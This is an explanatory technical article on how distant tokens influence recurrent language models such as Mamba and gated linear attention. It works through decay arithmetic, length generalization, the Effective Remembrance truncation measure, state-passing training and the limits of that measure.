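# Measuring how strongly distant tokens influence a recurrent model's output

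## How a recurrent model carries the past, and what there is to measure

A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. After each token, it assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the next-token distribution. Transformers, the dominant design, compute this distribution from stored representations of all the earlier tokens, so their memory grows with the text. A recurrent model instead has a fixed-size array of numbers, called the state, which it updates once per token. Earlier text can affect the prediction only through the state. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent, as is gated linear attention. Some large current systems mix the two designs. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, as Wang and Reid note in *Residual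 Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026).

Saving memory this way makes the model harder to inspect. At token 5,000 of a text, a Transformer still has a separate entry for token 12, but a recurrent model has the contributions of all 5,000 tokens mixed together in the same numbers, with no record of which token contributed what. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly token 12 still affects the output, and they have proposed several methods that measure different things.

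Most of these measurements use two standard scores, loss and perplexity, and lower is better for both. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 have the same average loss, and so the same perplexity.

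### The recurrence

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write a recurrent layer as two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at position t (for simplicity, a single number), h_t is the state, a list of N numbers, and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state survives, B_t how the new input enters, and C_t which combination of the state's numbers comes out. At position 0 there is no old state yet, so standard implementations of Mamba set h_(−1) to zero, which amounts to starting with no earlier text. (Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, count positions from 1 and write h_0 = 0 for the same thing.)

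Substituting the first equation into itself removes the recursion. After three tokens the state is A_2 A_1 B_0 x_0 + A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2, and in general

y_t = Σ C_t (A_t A_(t−1) ··· A_(s+1)) B_s x_s, summed over s from 0 to t,

where the product for s = t is empty and counts as 1. Each earlier input is one term of a sum, and every token after it has multiplied that term by one more A. A start from some other state would add a further term, C_t (A_t ··· A_0) h_(−1).

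The scalar case shows what this does. Let the state be a single number, let B and C equal 1, and let A be a constant a = 0.9. Inputs of 1, 0 and 2 give states of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 + 2 = 2.81. The unrolled sum gives the same result: 0.9² × 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.81. A token k steps back has weight a^k, and small differences in a become enormous over long distances:

| Decay a | Weight 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 5,000 tokens back |
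|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻²² |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

A constant a treats a surname and a comma alike. Modern recurrent models instead compute the decay from the token itself. In Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023), each token produces a positive step size Δ_t, by way of a linear function and the softplus curve ln(1 + e^z). The decay is then A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a diagonal matrix of learned negative numbers, so each number in the state fades at its own rate. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case (one state number, A = −1, B = 1) the update becomes

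h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t,

where g_t is a gate between 0 and 1, the sigmoid of the linear function. If that function gives −5, the gate is about 0.007: the layer keeps 99.3% of its old state and admits almost nothing of the token. If it gives +5, the proportions swap and the layer all but resets. One quantity thus controls both writing and erasing, and a token that enters strongly also pushes out what was there. Under the paper's default initialization the slowest decay is about 0.999 per token before training begins, which is the middle row of the table.

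Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), simplifies this by replacing the diagonal matrix with a single number a_t between 0 and 1. This number shrinks the whole state of a head, which is one of several recurrences that run side by side in a layer. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a design between the earlier one and Mamba-2. Its state is a matrix, and each row has its own decay, computed from the token as a sigmoid raised to the power 1/16. The exponent slows forgetting. For example, a sigmoid value of 0.5, which would halve the row at every token, becomes 0.958. In all three designs, a past token's weight is a product of different factors, one for each token since, instead of a^k.

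A real model stacks dozens of such layers, and a final linear map turns the last layer's output into a score for each vocabulary entry. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 56 layers of 128 heads, where each head has a state of 64 by 128 numbers. Together the states hold 58.7 million numbers, however long the text so far is.

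In a stacked model, the input x_t to every layer after the first already mixes in earlier tokens, and the layer computes its decay from that mixture. An early token can therefore affect the output by changing how quickly information from other tokens decays in a higher layer. The unrolled sum is exact for one layer with its gates taken as given, but it does not capture all of a token's influence on the final distribution.

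### Length generalization and the passkey task

Developers train a model on sequences of a fixed number of tokens, called its training length. Nothing in the recurrence depends on position, so a recurrent model can run past that length without modification, but it may not predict well there. To measure how well it does, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use position-wise perplexity. They average the loss at position t across many sequences, then exponentiate.

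Position-wise perplexity(t) = exp( average of −ln q(x_t | x_0, …, x_(t−1)) )

Here q is the model's next-token probability. In a model that works well, the perplexity curve falls steeply over the first tokens, as context accumulates, and then flattens. Length generalization means that the curve does not rise again past the training length. Formally, let p* be the lowest position-wise perplexity within the training length and t* the position where it occurs. The model length-generalizes up to position T if perplexity stays at or below p* from t* to T. This definition is very strict, since one noisy position just above p* would violate it, so in practice one judges by the shape of the curve.

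Several well-known recurrent models do much worse on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that perplexity climbs past the training length for the official Mamba and Mamba-2 models, trained at 2,048 tokens, and for gated linear attention models that they trained at 512. Whether a model fails this way may not depend on its design alone. Yang and colleagues trained gated linear attention on 2,000-token sequences and found that it still performed well at lengths up to 18,000 tokens on one of their two test sets, while Mamba did poorly beyond 4,000. Longer training sequences also helped in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's experiments, but training on more text hurt. A small Mamba-2 model with a training length of 1,024 began to fail only after it had been trained on more than 7.5 times as much text as the usual scaling rule recommends for its size.

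A flat perplexity curve is weak evidence about memory, however, because a model that used only the last 2,048 tokens would also pass the test. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), a study of Transformers, reports a real case. Mistral, with attention restricted to a sliding window of recent tokens, kept a low perplexity far beyond its training length but could retrieve a number only if it lay inside the window. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, the Goomba Lab blog post that accompanies the recurrent-model paper, calls the perplexity property "length robustness" and reserves "length generalization" for solving tasks that span more than the training length. The formal definition concerns only perplexity.

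The usual test of recall over a distance is the passkey task, which Mohtashami and Jaggi introduced in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (2023). The prompt begins with a warning that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. Repeated filler sentences about green grass and blue sky follow, with a statement of the key somewhere among them, and the prompt ends with a request for the key. In the original version, the key is a random number from 1 to 50,000 at a random position, and an answer counts as correct if the first integer in the next 100 generated tokens matches it. Later users often fix the depth of the key instead, as in *Screening Is Enough* (2026), so that accuracy can be shown on a grid of text length against key position.

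Recurrent models can do very well at passkey retrieval. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 model on passkey texts of 2,048 tokens, setting the model's state at the start of each text to random noise matched to the states at the end of training sequences. The model then found the key every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. This shows that the recurrence can carry information that far once training has taught the model which digits to keep and which filler to ignore, but ordinary text doesn't indicate in advance what will matter later.

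### Capacity, retention, influence and benefit

A correct passkey answer shows that the whole chain from token to prediction worked. A wrong one does not show where it broke. Take a long inspection report that names the surveyor, Halvorsen, once. Some 5,000 tokens later the model has to predict the next word. Four questions arise about that name:

- Capacity: could the state hold the name along with whatever else it must carry?
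- Retention: is information about the name still in the state?
- Influence: would the next-token distribution differ if the name had been another, or absent?
- Benefit: does the name's presence raise the probability of the word that actually comes next?

A yes to a later question implies a yes to the ones before it. If the name helps, it must change the output. If it changes the output, it must have left some trace in the state, which is the only route from the name to the output, and the state must have had room for that trace. None of these implications holds in reverse. The trace may also contain less than the name, since a state could preserve the fact that somebody signed the survey but lose who it was.

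A recurrent model can lose information that its state has room to hold. Yarden and colleagues cite a theorem by Wen, Dang and Lyu that the length of context from which a recurrent model can reliably retrieve is at most proportional to the size of its state. In their own test, the prompt names a person, then lists a phonebook, then asks for that person's number, so the model needs to keep only one entry. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, far less than a state of 58.7 million numbers can hold. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Writing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phonebooks.

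To see whether the information had reached the state, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with professions and trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the right profession from the state. The probes did worse without the flag, but that alone could mean only that the information was in a form they could not read. An intervention gave stronger evidence. When the researchers scaled up the gates at the ten digits of the target number, and changed nothing else, accuracy became nearly perfect. The state had room for the number, but the model had not written it strongly enough. What a model drops also depends on the kind of token. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the input from Mamba's state and found that they lost substantially more of organization names and mathematical tokens.

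**Retention without influence.** The second equation allows the state to hold information that has no effect on the current output. Suppose the state is the pair (7, 3), where the 7 encodes Halvorsen, and the current token produces C_t = (0, 1). The output is 3, and it would be 3 whatever the first number was. If a later token produces C_t = (1, 0), the output is 7 and the name is recovered intact. Mamba computes C_t from the current token so that what is read from the state can depend on that token. The name should matter a great deal after "the survey was signed by" and not at all in the middle of "for the time being", though the state may hold it equally well in both places. Influence at one position therefore does not measure how well the state retains the name.

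The experimental evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. Wang and Reid gave Mamba models lists of 80 words and decoded the states with a linear map from states to vocabulary scores. Towards the end of the list, an average of 7.5 earlier words were among the five highest-scoring at some layer of Mamba, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. They stress that a direction in the state can be readable without changing the output. In Mamba-2, for instance, the intermediate steps of reasoning problems were easy to read from the states, yet one method of editing those states produced the intended new answer in only 1 of 90 trials. The editing method may have been poor. Their decoder is also built from average derivatives of the model's later activations, which favours directions that tend to affect later computation.

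**Influence without benefit.** Suppose the next words are "countersigned by Dahl". The model gives Dahl a probability of 0.30 without Halvorsen in the context and 0.10 with it. The name Halvorsen therefore has a large influence but a negative benefit, since it raises the loss from 1.20 to 2.30. Measuring benefit requires knowing the true continuation, whereas measuring influence only requires comparing two outputs of the model.

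Something like this seems to happen past the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the largest official Mamba-2 model they tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, gives a very different output distribution at position 8,192 if the earliest tokens are missing. Its perplexity is also much higher there than within its training length of 2,048. Both results are averages over many texts, and neither shows that the early tokens' influence causes the higher perplexity.

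## Effective Remembrance: comparing the full context with a truncated one

The comparison behind that result is Effective Remembrance, a measure that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu introduced to find out how much the early part of a text still affects a prediction made far later. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the whole text and once from a truncated context, meaning only the most recent part of it. The measure is the distance between the two predictions:

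EffRem_T(t) = d( q(· | x_0, …, x_T), q(· | x_t, …, x_T) )

Here T is the position of the last token read, t is the position of the first token kept, and q(· | …) is the entire next-token distribution. At t = 1,000, the truncated context lacks tokens 0 to 999. The formula doesn't use the true next token, so it measures how much the missing tokens change the prediction, not whether they improve it.

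For the distance d, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu normally use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(q, q′) = ½ Σ |q(v) − q′(v)|, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

(The formula printed in their paper has a misplaced prime, q(x′) instead of q′(x). Read literally, it would compare two tokens under one distribution.)

For example, with a vocabulary of three words, the full context might give probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the truncated context (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, and the total variation is half of that, 0.2. We halve the sum because any probability that leaves one word must go to another, so the sum counts every shift twice. Here, 0.2 of the probability has moved from the first word to the other two. Total variation is 0 when the distributions are identical and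 1 when no word has a positive probability under both.

### Computing the measure

A recurrent state mixes all its tokens together, so we can't delete the old ones from it and need a separate run for each truncated prediction. We first run the model on the full text and store the final distribution. Then, for each truncation point t, we reset the state to zero, feed in tokens t to T, and compute the distance between the new final distribution and the stored one. Averaging over many texts at each t gives a curve of distance against t.

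With T = 8,192 and a truncation point every 512 tokens, this takes one full run and 15 shorter ones. Together, the 16 runs process about 70,000 tokens, 8.5 times as many as the full run alone. Trying every possible t would mean processing about 33.6 million tokens per text. Cífka and Liutkus (2022) point out in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* that a run started at t also yields a prediction after every later token, so one set of runs covers many end positions.

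Truncating at t sets the state h_(t−1) to zero. For a single layer with fixed gates, this removes only the term C_T (A_T ··· A_t) h_(t−1) from the output. In the earlier scalar example, with a decay of 0.9 and inputs of 1, 0 and 2, the full run ended at 2.81. A run that starts from the second input ends at 2. The difference of 0.81 is the first input after two steps of decay. Effective Remembrance also captures the indirect effects of early tokens on the decays in higher layers, because it compares final outputs.

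Cífka and Liutkus argue that a truncated context is a natural input for a language model, because developers usually join documents and cut them into fixed-length chunks for training, so models routinely start in the middle of a document. This argument applies to truncated contexts up to the training length.

The value at t = 0 is always zero because both predictions then come from the same text. The measure is cumulative, so the value at t reflects the removal of all the tokens before t at once. In the inspection report that names Halvorsen early on, truncating at t = 1,000 removes the name along with the date, the address and everything else in the first thousand tokens. A value of 0.2 could come from any of these, or from several in combination.

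Effective Remembrance can also fall as more tokens are removed. Suppose that removing the first token changes the prediction from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and that removing the second as well gives (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). Effective Remembrance then goes from 0 to 0.2 and back down to 0.05. The final value is low because the two tokens have sizeable but roughly opposite effects on the prediction.

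Cífka and Liutkus had already tried to divide a cumulative value of this kind among individual tokens. Their measure compares the same two predictions but uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)) over the vocabulary, with p for the full context and q for the truncated one. In the three-word example it is 0.085. They extend the truncated context backwards one token at a time and credit each token with the resulting drop in divergence. In a passage about an owl that swoops through a dining-room window, "owl" and "swoop" produced large drops when the model was predicting "birds". These scores can be negative. A large score means only that the token adds something to the tokens that follow it, not that it matters in isolation. The same caution applies to the steps in an Effective Remembrance curve.

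### The published curves

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured Effective Remembrance on validation texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They set T to four times each model's training length, so T was 8,192 for the official Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models and 2,048 for the gated linear attention models.

They expected a well-behaved model to give a value near 0 when t is far below T, because the opening of an ordinary text should barely affect the output thousands of tokens later. The value should then rise towards 1 as t approaches T and the truncated context shrinks to a few words.

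For the official Mamba-2 models, by contrast, the curves "immediately jump up and then gradually taper off", as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu write in their blog post. Every curve starts from zero, so a jump at small t means that dropping a short piece of the opening changes a prediction made some 8,000 tokens later. In their example, a model reads either the whole text or only the part from position 4,096 onwards. The total variation between the two predictions approaches 1, even though the truncated context still contains about 4,000 tokens.

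An average close to 1 is a strong result because no text can score above 1 to offset low scores elsewhere. If the average were 0.95, for instance, at most a tenth of the texts could score 0.5 or less. An average of 0.5 would be much harder to interpret, since it could come from a moderate effect in every text or a total change in half of them and no change in the rest.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that these models depend too much on the initial tokens. A recurrent model, unlike one with a sliding window, cannot discard the earlier text. They argue that it fails on long texts because processing the earlier parts has impaired its handling of the recent context. This inference is open to dispute, partly because the full text is also four times longer than anything in training.

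They also suggest that a model whose training sequences always start from a zero state may learn to use the first few tokens to move quickly away from zero, and so overfit to those tokens. They offer this mechanism as an intuition and did not test it separately.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

Their broader explanation concerns the states that a model encounters in training. The mix of tokens in ordinary text is much the same at position 5,000 as at position 500, so if predictions are worse at the later position, the state is the likely cause.

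The state at position t has a distribution, D_t, across many texts. Training on sequences of T tokens exposes the model only to D_0 through D_(T−1). If the states at position 5,000 look different from all of these, training has never adjusted the model's output for them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's unexplored states hypothesis holds that recurrent models fail to length-generalize because training covers only a subset of the states they would reach if the recurrence ran indefinitely, and a model trained for long enough overfits to that subset.

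The hypothesis fits the two training effects described earlier. Longer sequences cover more of the states, and a longer training run gives a model more chance to overfit to the states it covers. The hypothesis also fits, less obviously, their finding that a small Mamba-2 model performed worse beyond its training length when they extended the learning-rate warm-up (the initial phase in which training updates gradually get larger) from 10% to 25% of training.

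Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found direct evidence that the states change. In the official 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048. A few heads in particular layers produced most of this growth, while the majority stayed stable.

*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, measured by the norm, or overall magnitude, of the states in its layers. The table gives the largest norm found at each input length.

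| Test texts | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile (mathematics) | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,158 |
| PG19 (books) | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,243 |

In both collections, the norm rises several-fold at some point past the training length and then levels off. This suggests that the states enter a range not reached during training and stay there. The timing differs between the collections, so the number of tokens is not the only factor.

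Lu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the learned matrix A, which sets the basic decay rates. Values that produce almost no decay let the state grow very large on long inputs, while values that produce very fast decay make it vanish. Rescaling A in trained models improved their performance on long texts. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the decay rates could cause the states to drift and the lack of training on drifted states could explain why the drift does harm.

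The size of the state is probably not the problem by itself. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a model could have larger states than the official model at almost every position and still length-generalize, as long as the distribution of those states stayed steady past the training length. They produced this model by changing the initial state of the training sequences.

### Four ways to change the initial state

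If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training a model on such states should fix it, even with short sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training the official Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, using four kinds of initial state instead of a zero state. With batches of half a million tokens, this took about 50 million tokens, or 0.02% of the original training.

| Method | Initial state during training | Result after 100 steps |
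|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Gaussian noise with the same variance in every layer | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, failure at 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Fitted noise | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of real final states, tracked for each layer and head | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| State Passing | The final state of a different sequence | Length generalization to 32,000 tokens at all sizes |
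| Truncated backpropagation through time | The final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | Length generalization to 32,000 tokens at all sizes |

The methods are ordered by how closely the initial state resembles one the model would really reach, and the results improve in the same order. Random noise also needs tuning. On a smaller model, too little noise had no effect and too much made predictions worse. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu think fitted noise fails at 1.3 billion parameters because each number is drawn independently, whereas the numbers in a large model's real state depend on one another. That explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure itself.

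State Passing is easy to implement. The training program shuffles the sequences and uses the final states from one batch as the initial states for the next. One time in ten, it starts from a zero state instead, so that the model still works on text with nothing before it.

Truncated backpropagation through time differs from State Passing only in keeping the chunks of a long text in order. The state carries over from one chunk to the next, but the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the model, stops at the boundary. The comparison between these two methods is the best evidence for the hypothesis. State Passing trains the model only on short texts, each starting from the state left by an unrelated one, and it works about as well. Exposure to realistic states therefore seems to be enough for stable perplexity, even without training on long documents.

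However, stopping the gradient can prevent a model from learning to store a fact, which it can do only if the later loss that depends on the fact can affect how it was stored. Jiang (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* with a recall task in which a model reads a list of new pairs and later has to give the partner of each queried item. Accuracy stayed near chance at 0.6% when the gradient was cut every 128 tokens in sequences of 1,024, but reached 96.3% with the full gradient. This is an extreme case because the cut separated most queries from the pairs needed to answer them. Models that have already learned to store facts over 2,048 tokens are less vulnerable to this problem, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw improvements on long-context tasks after their interventions.

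### How State Passing changes the curves

For their main comparison, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the models with State Passing for somewhat longer, using 500 steps for Mamba-2 and gated linear attention and 1,000 for Mamba-1. Perplexity no longer rose beyond the training length, and usable lengths increased from 2,000 tokens to up to 128,000. The method also worked on a small RWKV-v6, another recurrent model, trained on 256-token sequences.

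The Effective Remembrance curves changed along with perplexity, falling below those of the original models, most of all at small t. According to the blog post, the Mamba-2 curves now rise gradually, so removing distant tokens has little effect, and the effect grows as the truncation point approaches the end. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu take this to confirm that State Passing makes the models prioritize recent context. Some drop would be expected anyway, because State Passing trains a model to predict well from an initial state unrelated to the text.

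The curve for gated linear attention has a different shape. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report that tokens more than 512 positions from the end have little effect on the output, but that the effect is extreme at a distance of 512. With T = 2,048, the curve therefore rises steeply near t = 1,536. They note that 512 is the models' training length but do not explain the shape further.

Nothing in ordinary language changes at a distance of 512 tokens, so the rise there probably comes from the training. A truncated run of more than 512 tokens may end in the same kind of state as the full run, while a shorter one stays among the states that the model encountered in training. The rise would then occur where the truncated run becomes short enough to fit within the training length, and would be poor evidence of how much the particular tokens at that distance matter. Measuring models with other training lengths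 would test this, since the rise should move with the training length.

### Whether the choice of distance matters

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repeated the total variation measurement with two other ways of comparing distributions. The Jensen-Shannon distance averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their mean, then takes the square root. Cosine similarity treats the distributions as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting it from 1 gives a quantity that grows as the distributions diverge, although it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

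Here are all three for the earlier example and for a more drastic change, with natural logarithms in the Jensen-Shannon column:

| Full context | Truncated context | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

All three rank the same change as larger but give different sizes for it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found the same with real models, where the absolute values changed but the curves kept much the same shape. They checked the official Mamba-2 models and the versions trained with State Passing, on the Pile at T = 8,192.

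That agreement was found in these models and may not hold elsewhere. Suppose two distributions each give probability 0.5 to the same token and spread the other half evenly over separate sets of 1,000 tokens. Their total variation distance is 0.5, but 1 minus their cosine similarity is only about 0.001, because the shared token accounts for nearly all of each vector's length. Claims about the shape of a curve are therefore safer than claims that a value is high in absolute terms, and values from studies that use different distances are not comparable.

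### The same comparison in later work

Few later papers seem to use or criticise Effective Remembrance by name. The closest match is Kim's (2026) study of Transformers, *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*. It computes the total variation between the full-context prediction and one based on the last w tokens, which is the same quantity with the truncation point counted from the end of the context instead of the start. Kim does not cite Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, and wanted to find out how much of its stored context a Transformer could discard.

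In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Transformer, the value for literary text fell roughly as w^(−0.44) as the window grew from 2 to 256 tokens, or by a factor of about 8.5. With texts of 16,500 tokens and windows of 256 to 8,192, the exponent was 0.36, a further drop by a factor of about 3.5. This kind of decline, called a power law, is much slower than exponential decay, so distant context retains some influence in a Transformer too. Three other Transformers, of up to 3 billion parameters, also followed power laws over the shorter windows. The Effective Remembrance curve of such a model would be low over most of the text and rise steeply close to the end, much as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expected of a healthy model. Kim did not test recurrent models and notes that their curves may take another form.

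The fixed zero also affected one of Kim's early tests. On texts of 4,200 tokens, the value for a window of 4,096 dropped far below the trend because the truncation removed only 104 tokens. Low values at very small t are thus partly an artefact, which Kim avoided by using texts at least twice as long as the largest window. This artefact should lower the Mamba-2 curves at very small t, but they jump there instead.

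Research on the underlying failure has continued without using Effective Remembrance. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models to redraw handwritten characters from a sequence of image patches. Quality peaked at around twice the maximum number of patches used in training and collapsed beyond about four times, which they compare to the perplexity curves of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. Extra query tokens, which are used to request a given part of the image, did no harm until there were about 16 times as many as in training. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that queries are easier to process because they add no new information to the state. This would fit the unexplored states hypothesis, since such tokens should move the state less. However, they consider the causes still unclear, given how many explanations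 other researchers have proposed.

The newest models may not have the problem. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 model still predicts well on texts longer than those it was trained on, while a Mamba-2 model of the same size does not. Effective Remembrance curves for both models would show whether the early jump disappears in a recurrent model that generalizes to longer texts without special treatment of its initial state.

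## Does strong influence from distant tokens mean recent context is mishandled?

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu read their curves as a sign that the official Mamba-2 models handle recent context badly in long texts. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Removing the early tokens of a long text greatly changes the model's prediction.
2. In ordinary text, the next word should depend very little on tokens thousands of positions back.
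3. So the model depends too much on the early tokens.
4. So it mishandles the recent ones.

The conclusion that these models mishandle recent context is probably right, but the best evidence for it is their perplexity. A high Effective Remembrance does not establish it, because the same value can be a sign of good memory in another model or on another text.

### How much ordinary text depends on distant tokens

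The claim about ordinary text has good support. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected words that Transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters had predicted correctly and confidently, then looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which the model still got each word right. For 75–80% of the words, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in contexts of up to 7,000 tokens.

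Picking the right word is an easier test than reproducing the whole distribution, and Effective Remembrance compares whole distributions. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution to come within a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.1 of the full-context distribution, the context lengths needed were spread much more evenly, and some predictions needed nearly all the text. Their sample also leaves out every word the models got wrong.

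There is also a theoretical reason to expect weak dependence. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares an ideal predictor that knows the whole past of a sequence with the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens. It proves that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is, on average, at most I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between the sequence's past and future. This is the amount by which knowing everything so far reduces uncertainty about everything to come, measured here in nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.

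This follows from comparing a reader who starts in the middle of a text with one who knows the beginning. At each token, the first reader's expected extra loss equals the new information that the token gives about the beginning. These amounts add up to at most I, so over ℓ tokens they average at most I/ℓ. If the statistics of the text are steady, the expected extra loss shrinks as the reader goes on, so after ℓ tokens it is also at most I/ℓ.

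Suppose I is 200 nats and the window is 2,000 tokens. The average divergence is then at most 0.1 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation is at most about 0.22.

The theorem in effect limits an ideal model's Effective Remembrance, with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. If an ideal model had an average total variation of 0.95 with 4,096 tokens kept, the average divergence would be at least 1.8 nats, so text more than 4,096 tokens back would cut perplexity by a factor of six. Distant text helps far less in practice. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, found that a Transformer's perplexity on books hardly changed once it had 2,000 tokens of context. Values near 1 on ordinary text are therefore a sign that something is wrong, but they don't identify the cause.

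### What an average hides

The theorem also implies that average error is a poor measure of long memory, because a predictor without long memory can score well on it. In a random string of a million bits that repeats forever, every bit is an exact copy of the one a million steps earlier, yet a few dozen recent bits are usually enough to locate the current position in the string and predict the next bit. More generally, a predictor with a short window can do well on average even when a sequence has long dependencies, so long as there are not too many of them. Sharan and colleagues therefore consider their theorem "a kind of negative result" for settings such as language.

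In a novel from the data of Sun and colleagues, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens after the previous heading, "Chapter IV". Changing that earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the predicted "V" by more than 10 nats. If one token in 10,000 depends this strongly on distant context, losing that context adds only about 0.001 nats to the average loss.

Such tokens are somewhat more common in long government reports. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counts the tokens that a reference model predicts easily with the full context but whose loss rises by more than 2 nats when the model is given only the last 4,096 tokens. They make up 1.42% of the total. Another 25.2% are also easy with the full context, but the model predicts them slightly better without the distant text.

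Smaller benefits seem to be widespread. According to *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context makes more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting tested, and makes a smaller share harder to predict. The analysis counts tokens regardless of how much they gain, so a few could still gain a great deal.

Low averages of Effective Remembrance have the same weakness. An average of 0.02 could come from a tiny shift in every text or a complete change in one text out of fifty. We can reasonably expect distant tokens to hardly matter on average over the Pile, but we can't conclude from this whether a high value for one text is a mistake.

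### Comparing two bad predictions

Another difficulty is that the measure often compares two predictions made under conditions in which the model is known to fail. In the 8,192-token texts, truncating anywhere before about token 6,144 leaves a context that, like the full one, is longer than the models' training length of 2,048 tokens. This covers three-quarters of the curve, including the case that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu single out in their blog post, where the truncated context is about 4,100 tokens long. If the two predictions are wrong in different ways, the distance between them can be close to 1.

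A hypothetical model works normally up to 2,048 tokens, then puts 98% of its probability on a single word chosen by a scrambled function of everything it has read. Removing the first few tokens changes the chosen word, so Effective Remembrance jumps to about 0.98 almost immediately. Changing a comma ten tokens from the end would have the same effect. The score is high because the model is oversensitive to its entire context, though it can look like a fixation on the opening.

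Truncation also makes the token at the cut the first token of a text, read from a zero state. If Buitrago Ruiz and Gu are right that these models overfit to their first few tokens, the full run gives special weight to the real opening, while the truncated run gives it to words from the middle. The distance between the two predictions then reflects both the loss of the old opening and the effect of the new one. This could explain why the curves jump so early, since removing even a few tokens changes the opening. Subtracting the old tokens' contribution from the state, instead of restarting from zero, would avoid the problem.

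The curves also fall after the jump, which is another reason for caution. If the value were an amount of memory, it could not fall as more tokens are removed, because a longer removed section contains everything in a shorter one.

The value may fall because the truncated prediction gets better as its context shrinks towards the training length. Suppose the full context gives three words probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). A truncated context that is still too long gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which is at a distance of 0.85 from the full-context prediction. A shorter one gives a sensible, less confident (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), at a distance of 0.5. The value has fallen even though the model retains exactly the same information as before. The published curves don't show whether this happens in Mamba-2.

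### From strong influence to poor prediction

The better argument for the conclusion comes from a remark Buitrago Ruiz and Gu make before they introduce their measure. A model that used only the last 2,048 tokens would be working under the same conditions as in training, so it should predict about as well as it did then. Mamba-2 predicts worse than that when it has read all 8,192 tokens. A full run and a fresh run over the last 2,048 tokens process those tokens with the same weights and differ only in the model's state before the first of them. Having processed the earlier text must therefore be what makes the predictions worse.

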